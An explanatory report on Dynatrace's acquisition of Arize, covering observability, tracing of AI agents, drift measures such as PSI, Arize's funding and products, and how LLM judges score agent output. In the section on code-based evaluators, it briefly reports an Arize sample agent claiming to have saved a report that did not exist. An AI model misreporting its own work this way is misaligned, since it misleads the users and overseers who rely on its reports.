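# Dynatrace's $915 million acquisition of Arize

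## Why AI applications need a different kind of monitoring

Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has bought Arize, a San Francisco company whose tools record and score what AI applications do. Dynatrace (2026) announced the price, $915 million in cash and stock, on 13 August 2026. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported the purchase's completion on 2 October.

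Both companies work in observability, the practice of using the data a running software system emits, called telemetry, to work out what the system is doing and why it fails. Most programs emit little telemetry until developers instrument them by adding code that sends out a record of what the program does. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines an application as properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot a problem nobody foresaw without adding more instrumentation.

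OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing and sending telemetry, and no vendor owns it. It began as a merger of two earlier projects with the same aim, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. It is designed to leave data storage and display to other tools, such as those Dynatrace sells.

### What one purchase leaves behind

The OpenTelemetry project maintains a demonstration web shop made up of about twenty small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. According to OpenTelemetry's *Demo Architecture*, when a customer places an order, the front end passes it to a checkout service, which calls other services for the cart, product catalogue, currency conversion, shipping, payment and confirmation email. Checkout also puts the order on a queue, where the accounting and fraud-detection services collect it.

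The simplest record of this activity is a log, which is a timestamped message. The code in OpenTelemetry's *Checkout Service* logs the message "order placed" with the order number, total price, shipping cost and number of items. A log isn't necessarily tied to a particular customer's request, so an engineer with a million lines from a dozen services may struggle to find the few that belong to the same request.

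A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as orders per minute, the share of requests that fail, or the load on a processor. Metrics are good for noticing that something has changed since yesterday, but they don't show what happened to an individual customer.

To follow one customer, engineers use spans and traces. A span records one timed step, such as the call to the payment service. It has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of attributes, which in the checkout service include the order number and amount. It can also hold events. For example, when the payment goes through, checkout adds an event named "charged" with the transaction number. A trace is a set of linked spans that records everything done to serve one request. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains how identifiers link the spans. All the spans from one purchase carry the same trace ID, and every span except the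 first also carries the ID of its parent, the step that set it off. The first span, called the root, covers the request from beginning to end. Because the trace ID travels with the request between services, monitoring software can assemble spans from separate machines into one tree.

Monitoring tools usually draw a trace as a waterfall of horizontal bars, one for each span. If an order that normally takes one second takes five, an engineer might see that four of those seconds were spent in the shipping span, on the call that fetches a delivery quote, and know which team to alert.

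Application performance monitoring products do this at scale. They collect and store telemetry from all of a company's services, display it on dashboards, raise an alert when a metric crosses a threshold, and let engineers search the traces afterwards. In Dynatrace's walkthrough of its own product, which uses the demonstration shop, an engineer types "checkout" into a filter, picks one of the matching traces and sees its spans across the services. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's widely read handbook on running large services, recommends that dashboards include some form of four "golden signals": latency (how long a response takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). An engineer can measure latency, traffic and saturation without reading a response, but errors are harder to measure.

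### Language-model applications and agents

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text in reply. A language-model application is ordinary software built around such a model. When a user types a question, the software combines it with standing instructions and often with documents it has just looked up (a step called retrieval). It sends the resulting prompt to the model and shows the user the reply. A programmer sets the order of these steps in advance.

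In an agent, the language model chooses its own steps and uses tools to finish a task. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search of the product catalogue or a function that places an order. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a step limit. Two customers who make the same request may set off different sequences, one with two tool calls and the other with nine.

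The demonstration shop now has an agent too. A chatbot passes customers' messages to the agent, which can reach the shop's front end directly or through a server that offers the shop's functions as tools.

Tracing can be adapted to AI applications fairly easily. Arize's documentation defines a span as one model call, tool call or retrieval, a trace as one turn from the user's message to the reply, and a session as the whole conversation. A company that instruments its agent can therefore have a full record of what the agent did, but it still has to find out whether the agent's actions and replies were right.

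### How an answer can be wrong while every signal is normal

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether a solar filter fits the telescope she bought last year. The agent searches the catalogue, retrieves the page for a similar but larger filter, and replies politely and in good English that the one she asked about fits. She orders it, but it doesn't fit.

Every span behind that reply can be recorded without an error. OpenTelemetry gives each span a status of Unset, Error or Ok. Error marks a step in which an error occurred, for example because a server responded with HTTP 500, the web's code for an internal failure. Unset, the default, means that the step finished without an error. The catalogue search and the call to the model both finished, so the error rate on the dashboard does not change.

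Response time also doesn't show whether an AI application's output is correct. A model generates its output piece by piece, so a false sentence takes about as long as a true one of the same length. An agent that skips a required check may even finish sooner, which looks like an improvement on a latency chart.

The fault can also be hard to reproduce. Applications commonly have the model pick each next piece of text partly at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can produce different wording and sometimes a different answer. A tester may ask about the filter five times and get five correct replies. Conventional software also varies somewhat between runs, for example in the timing of messages between services, but a developer can normally expect the function that adds up an order to give the same total for the same basket. Much of software testing relies on this consistency,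 because it compares the output for a fixed input with a stored correct output.

A program can check an order total against the correct figure, but many questions to an agent have no stored correct answer to compare with. Many different replies to "which telescope would suit a ten-year-old?" could be good, and a program that compares strings of text cannot tell them from the bad ones. Someone has to set a criterion, such as recommending only products in stock or making only claims that the catalogue page supports, and then each reply has to be checked against it. This is called evaluation, and companies now use a second language model as the judge for much of it.

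Software could fail without returning an error code long before AI applications. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* counts a response with the success code HTTP 200 but the wrong content as an error, and warns that catching such cases can take quite different monitoring from catching HTTP 500s. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shopping cart system that is up 100% of the time but is still unreliable, because clicking on a pair of black shoes doesn't always put black shoes in the cart. A programmer can test for this exactly by comparing the item number the customer clicked with the one in the cart. No such test covers everything a customer might ask an agent in free text, so detecting wrong responses is a much larger part of monitoring an agent than of monitoring a web shop.

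An AI application may also get worse after release even if no one changes its code. Dynatrace's post explaining the purchase describes models that do well in development and then behave differently as data, prompts or users' habits change. Engineers call such a change drift, and measure it against a reference period. *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (NAND Research, 2026) places behavioural drift, output quality and the detection of hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) outside the scope of conventional application performance monitoring. AI observability is the wider practice of monitoring the quality of AI applications' output as well as their speed, errors and cost. Jason Lopatecki, Arize's chief executive, said in Dynatrace's announcement that the founders started the company because AI teams needed to know their agents were "actually working correctly, not just running".

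### Two groups of users, two sets of tools

AI engineers have mostly been the ones who check whether an agent is working correctly, while operations teams check whether it is running. The engineers build the application. When they change a prompt or swap models, they run the old and new versions on a set of test questions and compare the scores. When a reply is poor, they read the trace, which includes the model's input and output text. Operations teams, which include site reliability engineers and platform engineers, keep the finished service running. Google's *Monitoring* describes the purpose of their monitoring in terms of alerts, investigation and diagnosis. These teams look after hundreds of services, and the agent may be one of them.

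Dynatrace says the two disciplines evolved separately, and there are good reasons why they would. AI engineers need to store, read and score long passages of text, while operations teams need figures on thousands of machines within seconds. AI engineers also do much of their work before release, when operations has nothing to monitor. According to Dynatrace, developers often adopt a tool on their own well before their employer chooses a company-wide platform, so an AI team can already rely heavily on one product while operations has long since standardised on another.

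The arrangement breaks down when a fault on one side causes an error on the other. For example, if the shop's catalogue database slows down, the search tool may time out and return an empty list instead of an error. The agent then tells the customer that the shop does not sell telescopes. An AI engineer who opens the trace sees that the answer matched the empty search result, and may spend the afternoon rewriting the prompt. An operations engineer sees a slow database but doesn't know that it lost the shop a sale. Dynatrace's post lists several such causes, including delay in another service, a changed data source and a failed tool. They are a reason to use the older and newer kinds of monitoring together for AI applications, which was Dynatrace's stated case for the purchase.

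Outsiders can judge only roughly how common these problems are, because most of the figures come from Dynatrace, which sells products to address them. In a Dynatrace survey of 919 leaders of projects with agents, 51% named technical difficulty in managing and monitoring agents at scale as a top barrier to putting them into use, and 45% said they lacked clear rules for when an agent may act without a human. The company's research also found that 42% of organisations had limited real-time visibility for tracing and troubleshooting agents, and that 44% still reviewed the communication between agents by hand. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "limited visibility".

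A second survey suggests that the two camps may overlap. Dynatrace (2026) studied site reliability and platform engineering and reported that 67% of site reliability engineers named monitoring AI models as their top use case, while more than a third of platform engineers named tool integration as their biggest barrier. If those answers are representative, operations teams have already begun to take on the AI engineers' question, but with tools made for a different one. Mark Tomlinson, who runs performance and observability at the payments company FreedomPay, a Dynatrace customer, told TechTarget that companies would soon have millions of home-made agents and that most "are untested and will not scale".

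### Financial terms and dates

Investors follow Dynatrace's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscription contracts in force on a given date. Dynatrace (2026) calculates ARR by multiplying one day's revenue from all active subscriptions by 365, excluding month-to-month contracts and charges for usage above a customer's allowance. On 31 March 2026, ARR was $2,054 million, or about $5.6 million a day.

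Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Under GAAP, the accounting rules that American companies must follow, Dynatrace's operating profit for that year was $245 million on revenue of $2,018 million, a margin of 12%. Its non-GAAP operating margin was 29%, because the company adds back share-based pay and the payroll taxes on it, the gradual write-down of intangible assets such as acquired technology, and one-off items such as transaction costs. These items include several of the costs of an acquisition, so when a purchase lowers the non-GAAP margin, the cause is mostly that the acquired business has high running costs, such as salaries and computing, relative to its revenue.

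Companies use basis points to state small changes in such ratios. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of 100 basis points would lower a margin from 29% to 28%.

Dynatrace names its financial year after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. The first quarter ended on 30 June 2026 (Dynatrace, 2026), and the third runs from October to December. The August agreement fell in the second quarter, and the report of completion came on 2 October, in the third.

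## Arize from 2020 to 2026: from checking predictions to recording agents

Arize's founders met at TubeMogul, a video-advertising software company from Berkeley, California. Jason Lopatecki had co-founded it in 2008, and Aparna Dhinakaran worked on fraud detection there as an intern. TubeMogul went public in 2014, and Adobe bought it in 2016. Lopatecki then ran a machine-learning team at Adobe, while Dhinakaran spent three years at Uber building the systems that ran the company's models. In Foundation Capital's *Making AI work in the real world* (2026), Ashu Garg, an investor in both TubeMogul and Arize, describes a problem Lopatecki repeatedly faced at Adobe. A model would start making worse decisions while every system around it reported no problems, and neither the data scientist who built it nor the engineer on call could explain why.

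These were predictive models, which take in facts about a case, called features, and output a number or a category. For example, a model might estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent from its amount and the age of the customer's account. Engineers train these models on past cases whose outcomes they know.

Lopatecki and Dhinakaran founded Arize in 2020 to sell software for monitoring such models in use. Foundation Capital agreed to invest that February, when the company had no product or revenue. In a post that Arize (2026) published when it agreed to the sale, Lopatecki recalled that the company began as a mock-up made in InVision, a design tool. Foundation Capital's *Introducing Arize* compared the product to New Relic and Datadog, two established sellers of conventional monitoring software. Engineers would use Arize's dashboard to follow a model's predictions, work out whether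 a fault lay in the data, the software or the model, and see what the fault cost the business.

### Investors, customers and staff

Arize announced the amounts it raised in three of its funding rounds, and these can be checked against company charters. Forge's *Arize AI stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, takes the price and number of shares in each round from these charters. It also estimates the post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company at the price of the new shares, including the cash just raised.

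| Round | Date | Lead investor | Announced | Amount per Forge | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February 2020 | Foundation Capital | no figure | $4.02 million | $13.4 million |
| Series A | September 2021 | Battery Ventures | $19 million | $19.2 million | $80.5 million |
| Series B | September 2022 | TCV | $38 million | $38 million | $169 million |
| Series C | February 2025 | Adams Street Partners | $70 million | $69.1 million | $399.8 million |

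The two sets of figures agree closely. The seed investors bought about 30% of the company for $4 million. In each later round Arize issued two classes of shares, and dividing the amount raised from each class by its number of shares shows that the smaller class cost 10 to 20% less per share. Start-ups often issue a cheaper class when investors who advanced money earlier convert it into shares at a discount. If that happened here, Arize received some of the money before it announced the rounds, including up to $14 million of the Series C.

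Arize may have raised a fifth round, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Exa's *How Much Did Arize AI Raise?* (2026), a directory page that software compiles from the web, lists a $100 million Series D in April 2026, led by Capital One Ventures and Evolution Equity Partners. Arize never announced it. Evolution probably invested after February 2025, because it took no part in the four earlier rounds and Lopatecki thanked Evolution's John Cordo among his investors and board members in August 2026. The directory is the only source for the amount and the date. Arize had therefore raised about $130 million for certain, and perhaps $230 million.

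Datadog, a competitor of Dynatrace, invested in Arize in 2025. Arize (2025) listed it as a participant in the Series C, along with Microsoft's venture fund M12 and PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers. *A new era of observability is here* (Fu, Zauk and Ouyang, 2025) also lists Datadog among the firms investing alongside OMERS Ventures. Neither source gives the size of Datadog's stake. NAND Research calls it a minority holding and argues that it gave Datadog a view of Arize's technology and plans. That view may have been limited, because a small shareholder without a board seat may receive little beyond financial reports. Nobody from Datadog appears among the directors that Forge listed in February 2025, or among the investors and board members whom Lopatecki thanked the next year.

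The first customers Arize named were Adobe and Twilio, in a company release reprinted as AIwire's *Arize AI Raises $19 Million Series A Financing for Machine Learning Observability* (2021). Adobe used models to decide which advertising spots to buy, and Twilio used Arize to check language-processing models in its communications services. Arize (2022) added Uber, Spotify, eBay and New York Life, and said it tracked hundreds of billions of predictions a month. By 2025 the list included Booking.com, Duolingo, PepsiCo and Wayfair, "among hundreds more", and by 2026 Foundation Capital had added Reddit, Atlassian and Instacart. Adobe and Uber were the founders' former employers, and PagerDuty was both an investor and a customer. The lists show that large companies used the product, but not how much they paid. According to NAND Research, Arize disclosed neither its number of paying customers nor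 its annual recurring revenue.

TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* reported that Arize had 200 staff in August 2026 and a head office in Berkeley. Dynatrace (2026) and CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (2026) placed the head office in San Francisco. Arize gave its location as Berkeley in 2022 and again in February 2025. Dynatrace's description of Arize is almost identical to the 2025 one except for the city, so the head office most likely moved in between and TechTarget used the older address. Arize called itself a "remote first" company in 2022, so the address may be a poor guide to where people worked.

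### Drift in predictive models

A predictive model applies patterns from its training data, so drift, such as a change in customers' habits or criminals' methods, can make it less accurate. The surest way to notice this is to compare each prediction with the outcome, but the outcome often comes late. A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repaid, and a shop learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it. Arize's *Set up Drift Monitors*, a guide to its early product, recommended watching for drift in the features and predictions during the wait.

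A drift monitor compares recent data with a baseline period and raises an alert when the difference crosses a threshold. By default, Arize's monitors compared the last 72 hours with two weeks of earlier data, leaving a three-day gap so that the two periods did not overlap. Once it had at least 14 days of data, the software could set the threshold automatically, based on how much the measure normally varied.

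A monitor's baseline determines which kind of drift it can catch. Suppose the share of payments that a fraud model rates as high risk rises by half a percentage point a week. A baseline that moves forward in time rises too, so the monitor detects almost no difference. If the baseline is the training data, the difference reaches 13 points in half a year. Arize's guide recommended a moving baseline for sudden drift and training data for gradual drift. The moving baseline was the default, so a customer who kept it could miss gradual drift.

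For the difference itself, Arize mainly used the population stability index (PSI). According to NannyML's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, it has been common for 15 to 20 years, especially in finance, where lenders apply it to credit-scoring models. The engineer sorts the values of one variable into bins and works out what share of cases falls into each bin in the baseline (the expected share) and in the recent window (the actual share). Then:

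PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the fraud example, suppose that the model used to rate half of all payments as low risk, 30% as medium and 20% as high, and now rates 40%, 30% and 30% that way.

| Bin | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
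| Low risk | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative. Rises and falls therefore cannot cancel out, and the index is zero only if every share stayed the same. The low-risk and high-risk bins both moved by ten points, but the high-risk bin contributes almost twice as much because ten points is a larger change relative to 20% than to 50%.

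Swapping the two periods leaves PSI at 0.063. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, does depend on the order. In this example it is 0.032 in one direction and 0.030 in the other, and PSI is the sum of the two. Arize gave PSI's symmetry as one reason for making it the default, since engineers looking for a fault often swap one baseline for another.

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.10 as little change, 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as significant. By that rule, 0.063 is little change, even though the model now flags 50% more payments as high risk. The cut-offs have no theoretical basis, and the index depends on the number of cases and how the engineer draws the bins. If the shop merged the medium and high bins, the same payments would give 0.041. With ten bins and only 100 payments in each period, chance would produce an average PSI of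 about 0.18 even if nothing had changed. With 100,000 payments in each period, this effect almost disappears. The formula fails if a bin is empty in one period, because it then involves dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero.

An engineer can work around these measurement problems, but a more basic limitation is that PSI doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. Suppose thieves find a method that the fraud model rates as low risk, and the model starts rating an equal number of honest customers as high risk. The shares stay at 50, 30 and 20%, so the PSI of the predictions is zero even though the model is failing. PSI can also rise because a model is working, since a good model should flag more payments during a wave of card theft. The PSI of 0.063 above could reflect either a failing model or a wave of theft, and an engineer can tell which only from the later disputes.

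Monitoring the features as well helps somewhat, but NannyML points out that the index measures one variable at a time. Large orders from new accounts, the suspicious combination, could become five times as common while large orders and new accounts each stayed as common as before, and a separate index for each would not detect the change.

### Language models and Phoenix

Even this indirect check worked less well for language models. Their output is text, which doesn't sort naturally into bins, and for many questions no later event reveals the correct answer. For text and images, Arize's early product compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent content. It calculated the average embedding in each of two periods and measured the distance between the averages. A shop could learn from this that customers had started asking about something new, but not whether they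 were getting good answers.

Garg dates the change in Arize's market to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In his account, companies stopped training their own models and began renting access to other firms' models, so AI engineers replaced data scientists as the buyers of monitoring tools. The engineers' main task became deciding what a good answer was and testing for it. Arize had to rework its product, sales, marketing and finances at the same time. Garg was an investor in Arize and wrote this on the day of its sale, but Arize's releases after ChatGPT show that its product did change.

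Arize launched Phoenix in April 2023, according to Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability* (2024), an interview with Dhinakaran. Phoenix is a program that developers can run on their own computers to record and inspect what an AI application does. They add instrumentation to the application, which sends its spans to Phoenix. There they can read the prompts and replies, save interesting cases as a test set, and rerun the set after changing a prompt.

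Phoenix is free to download and run, and Arize reserves no features for paying customers. Arize calls it open source. Its licence, the Elastic License 2.0, lets users read and change the code but restricts them from offering Phoenix to others as a managed service, so another company can't sell a competing hosted version. Langfuse, which makes a competing tool, calls Phoenix "source-available" instead, because the licence has not been approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. Langfuse is right about the licence, though it has a commercial interest in the distinction because its own main product uses the much less restrictive MIT licence. The difference rarely matters to a company that only wants to monitor its own agents.

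In February 2025 Arize reported more than two million downloads of Phoenix a month. Phoenix had far fewer users than that, because automated systems often download a package again every time they build or test an application. Still, the figure suggests that many developers used Phoenix routinely, and they were possible customers for a paid product. Arize continued to develop Phoenix after the sale, releasing version 22.0.1 on 21 November (Arize, 2026).

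### OpenInference and OpenTelemetry's conventions

A trace is useful to a monitoring tool only if the tool can identify each field. One developer might store the name of a language model under "model" and another under "engine_name", and software that looks only for "model" will miss "engine_name". Semantic conventions standardize these names. OpenTelemetry has long had conventions for ordinary web traffic and databases, but in 2023 it had no settled ones for AI applications, so Arize wrote its own and published them as OpenInference.

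OpenInference builds on OpenTelemetry and uses its format for spans and traces. According to OpenInference's documentation, that general format needed additions because a call to a language model carries a list of messages, standing instructions and descriptions of tools, which a single text field cannot represent properly. Developers also need to count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, because model providers usually charge by the token.

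OpenInference's main addition to OpenTelemetry is a label for what a step does. OpenTelemetry has "span kinds", but these describe a program's part in a network exchange, such as server or client, so a call to a language model and a call to a weather service are both client spans. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* describes a second set for AI applications. Model calls, tool calls and retrievals each get their own kind (LLM, tool and retriever), and an agent span encloses the model and tool calls that belong to one agent. Other kinds cover steps such as re-ranking search results or checking an input against safety rules. The label goes into an ordinary attribute named `openinference.span.kind`, so a span can carry both labels, and monitoring software that doesn't support OpenInference can still store the span and draw it in a waterfall.

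OpenTelemetry has since developed its own conventions, whose names begin with `gen_ai`. The field for the model's name is `llm.model_name` in OpenInference and `gen_ai.request.model` in OpenTelemetry. In the spring of 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document for agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still had the status "Development", which meant that names could change. The agent document specified that existing instrumentation should keep its current names by default and let users opt in to newer ones. Even applications that followed OpenTelemetry could therefore use different versions of its conventions.

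When a span arrives with `gen_ai` fields, Arize's commercial platform copies the messages, token counts, tool calls and retrieved documents into the matching OpenInference fields. If a span already has an OpenInference value, Arize keeps it and discards the `gen_ai` one. If the platform doesn't recognise the type of operation, it leaves the span kind blank. Some developers write both sets of fields instead of choosing one, and the software library documented in Docs.rs' *openinference-semantic-conventions 0.1.1* has functions for this.

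If OpenTelemetry's names become the stable standard, any monitoring company will be able to read the same AI traces, and Arize will gain less from having written the first conventions. Arize's customers would benefit, because they could change supplier without instrumenting their applications again.

### Arize AX

Arize earned its money from Arize AX, a proprietary platform that it hosts for customers. Langfuse notes that customers on the most expensive plan can also run it on their own machines. AX records traces as Phoenix does, but adds features that large companies need once an application is in use, such as continuous monitoring and alerts. It still supports predictive models, so a bank can watch its credit-scoring model for drift and trace its customer-service agent on the same platform.

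According to the product's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, engineers can replay a failed request, compare successful and failed runs, and see which version of a prompt was in use when the agent gave a particular answer. An assistant called Alyx answers questions about the traces in ordinary language. Lopatecki's post on the sale also mentions Arize Signal and Arize Managed Agents, in which agents work through the recorded data and try to repair the customer's system. Lopatecki, whose company sells tracing tools, forecast that such repairs would require software to trace a hundred times more data than it does now, but offered no calculation. Lopatecki gave the expected increase as a reason for joining a company experienced in handling telemetry in bulk.

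### The trace of a wrong refund answer

A hypothetical example shows what recording an agent adds. On 20 June, a customer asks a shop's refund agent whether she can return the telescope from order 4471, which arrived 45 days earlier, on 6 May. Since January, the shop has accepted returns for 60 days after delivery, so she has until 5 July, but the agent politely tells her that she is too late.

The trace has six spans. The first is the root, and the other five are its children.

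| Span | Kind | Input | Output | Tokens in / out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund agent | Agent | The customer's question | "Returns close after 30 days, and your telescope arrived 45 days ago." | – | 3.4 s |
| 2. First model call | LLM | Standing instructions, list of tools, the question | Request to look up order 4471 | 640 / 25 | 0.9 s |
| 3. Order lookup | Tool | Order number 4471 | Telescope, $240, delivered 6 May | – | 0.1 s |
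| 4. Second model call | LLM | All of the above, plus the order record | Request to search the shop's policies for "telescope return period" | 730 / 22 | 0.8 s |
| 5. Policy search | Retriever | "telescope return period" | One page, "Returns policy 2025": returns accepted within 30 days of delivery | – | 0.2 s |
| 6. Third model call | LLM | All of the above, plus the policy page | The reply to the customer | 910 / 48 | 1.3 s |

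OpenInference has a named field for each of these items except the times, which every span already includes. The three LLM spans store the prompt in `llm.input_messages`, the reply or tool request in `llm.output_messages`, and the two token counts in separate fields. The order lookup span stores the tool's name in `tool.name`, and the policy search span stores the page it found, including the text, in `retrieval.documents`.

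The prompt grows from 640 to 910 tokens as the software adds each result to it. In total, the model reads 2,280 tokens and writes 95. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the conversation costs about half a cent. The five steps take 3.3 seconds, and the agent's own code takes the remaining tenth of a second. None of these figures is unusual, and no step ended in an error.

An AI engineer who knows the answer is wrong can work backwards from it. The reply makes two claims, the 45 days and the 30-day limit. The 45 days are correct, because the lookup in span 3 returned the right delivery date and the model counted properly. The 30-day limit is false, so the engineer looks for where it first appears. It is in the prompt of span 6, so the model did not invent it. It came from span 5, the retriever span, where the search returned the policy for 2025. The search words from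 span 4 were sensible, so the fault first shows in span 5, although the customer saw it in the output of span 6.

Different contents in the same six spans would indicate a different fault. If span 5 had returned the current 60-day policy and the model had still written "30 days", the error would have been in span 6, and the engineer might change the prompt or the model. If span 4 had contained a request for the return period for books, the search would have worked correctly but the request would have been wrong.

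The trace does not show why the search returned an old page. Perhaps nobody removed that page from the collection in January, or nobody added the new one. The engineer has to check the collection to find out. After correcting it, she can search the stored traces for every other conversation in which span 5 returned the 2025 page, and the shop can write to the customers it wrongly turned away.

All of this depends on knowing that the answer was wrong, which none of the six spans records. The customer might complain, or she might keep the telescope and say nothing. A second language model could judge each reply, but it would have passed this one if it checked only whether the reply agreed with the retrieved page.

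## How AI output is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Arize sells several kinds of evaluator that could have marked the refund agent's answer as wrong. By Arize's definition, an evaluator reads recorded data and returns a numeric score, an explanation and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

### Code, people and models as scorers

The cheapest evaluator is a short program that applies a fixed rule. It can test whether a reply has the required format, whether the agent used a forbidden tool, or whether a response took too long. Arize's *How to build agent evals from traces* gives the rule of thumb that a program is enough when two reviewers with the same evidence and criterion could never disagree. In the guide's example, a program checks that an agent's report on shares mentions every stock symbol the user asked about. Even this check needs care, because a simple search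 for the symbol CAT also finds it inside "category". A report can also pass the check and still be wrong about the company.

A program can also check things outside the trace. Arize's sample agent sometimes said it had saved a report when no file existed, because its environment did not let it write files. The conversation looked normal, but a program that looked for the file caught the failure. A shop could similarly look up the payment record whenever its agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way. Arize advises running such checks close to the agent, at the time of the action, and recording the result in a span.

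When a criterion depends on meaning, a person can read the reply and label it. Arize's *Human review* describes queues that show outside experts only the items they need to label, so a shop's returns manager would not have to learn a tool made for engineers. People handle ambiguous cases well, but they are slow and expensive, and they apply a criterion less consistently as the number of items grows. Companies therefore have people label a small sample and use those labels to test a cheaper scorer.

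That scorer is usually an LLM judge, a language model that receives a criterion and the material to score. Arize supplies ready-made judges with Phoenix that check, for example, whether a reply agrees with the retrieved documents, whether the agent chose the right tool, and whether the user sounds frustrated. In October 2026, Arize widened the choice of models for its Decision Judge, which answers yes-or-no, multiple-choice and scoring questions without writing an explanation (Arize, 2026). Arize recommends it to customers who want a confidence score with each decision.

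An agent can reach a good answer by a bad route, for example by looking up the same order four times or sending a refund before checking the delivery date. To score the route, software extracts the agent's tool calls in order and gives them to an LLM judge, along with the user's request and the list of available tools. Arize lets engineers add a reference sequence of tool calls for comparison. The comparison can penalise an agent that found another acceptable route, so a rule such as "check the delivery date before refusing a return" is often a better criterion than a full list of steps.

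In a newer method, the judge is an agent that opens the recorded traces, selects which parts to read and scores them using written instructions. Arize runs these judges on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has offered them to enterprise customers in a closed test. Arize acknowledges that they cost more, take longer and give more variable results than a single call to a model.

Engineers also have to decide how much of the record a judge sees. When a bank customer asks for her balance, the assistant might ask which account she means and give the balance in its next reply. The first reply looks unhelpful on its own, so the judge needs the whole conversation to recognize that the assistant succeeded. But longer records cost more to judge and may exceed the judge's input limit. Arize cuts off each value it passes to a judge at 100,000 characters, with higher limits for some models, so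 the decisive step in a very long trace may be cut.

### From a failure to a test and back

Arize advises engineers to read traces before they write any evaluator. They describe each failure in plain words, group similar ones, and rank the groups by frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose the shop's engineers read 60 traces and find four replies based on outdated pages, two about the wrong product, and one that promised a refund nobody paid. The unpaid refund is the rarest failure, but it may well rank first because of its severity.

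The engineers then save the inputs from good and bad conversations as a test set and note what a good result for each must contain. For the telescope question, that is the current 60-day policy. The agent fails this question at first, so the engineers can use it to measure improvement. Once the agent passes reliably, the question becomes a regression test, which checks that working behaviour has not broken, and a new failure can block a release.

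The engineers can now compare the scores of old and new versions of the agent on this test set. Arize's *Run evals on your data* calls this "offline evaluation" and scoring live traffic "online evaluation". Engineers can use the same evaluator for both.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Suppose the old version passes 88 of 100 test questions and the new one passes 91, because the change fixed seven questions and broke four. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The engineers would learn more by reading the replies to the 11 questions whose result changed than by comparing the two scores.

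Running an agent once also doesn't show how consistently it succeeds. Arize gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9999% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 5.6% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. Such an agent is good enough for a person who picks the best of ten drafts, but not for a shop that lets it send refunds unsupervised.

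After release, the evaluator scores a sample of live conversations, and engineers add confirmed failures to the test set. Arize automated parts of this work in October 2026. An engineer can now turn a problem found by Signal, Arize's tool for finding faults in traces, into an evaluator that scores new traffic. Another agent, Eval Health, looks for parts of an application that no evaluator covers and evaluators that have stopped working, and proposes repairs for a person to accept. On 29 October Arize added an alert for scoring tasks that fail, for example because an access key has expired or a provider has retired the judge model. Without the alert, customers might not notice the gap in their charts for days.

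### Writing a judge and checking it against people

Arize recommends a separate judge for each criterion, because a "fail" from a judge of accuracy, tone and completeness together does not tell an engineer what to fix. The prompt sets out the decision, the evidence the judge may use and the conditions for each label. A prompt for the refund agent might read:

> Check what the reply says about returns against the shop's current policy and the order record. Use only the customer's question, the order record, the policy and the reply, all given below. Answer PASS if every statement about returns agrees with the policy and the order record, FAIL if at least one contradicts them or has no basis in either, and CANNOT TELL if the policy or the order record is missing or does not cover the question. Name the statement that decided the label.

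Software fills in the four pieces of evidence for each conversation. The judge can label a reply "cannot tell" instead of guessing, and those replies go to a person. Engineers usually add a few labelled examples of borderline replies. The judge's explanation helps them find faults in the prompt, but a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong label.

This judge should catch the telescope answer because it receives the current policy from the shop's own records. Arize's ready-made judge for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents would probably pass the answer. According to Arize's *Faithfulness*, that judge tests whether a reply agrees with the context provided, here the outdated policy page, and isn't meant to check general facts. A buyer who thinks "hallucination detection" means detecting false statements will expect too much of the tool.

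To check a judge, people label a set of replies by the judge's criterion, and engineers compare their labels with the judge's. If the people disagree with one another, the company has to clarify the criterion first. The engineers read the cases where the judge and the people disagree, revise the judge's prompt and run the judge again. They hold back some labelled replies for a final test, because a prompt will do better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones. Arize's *Align evals to human feedback* recommends at least 50 to 100 labelled examples before a company relies on the results. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* claims that adjusting a judge this way improves its agreement with people by 30 to 50%, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

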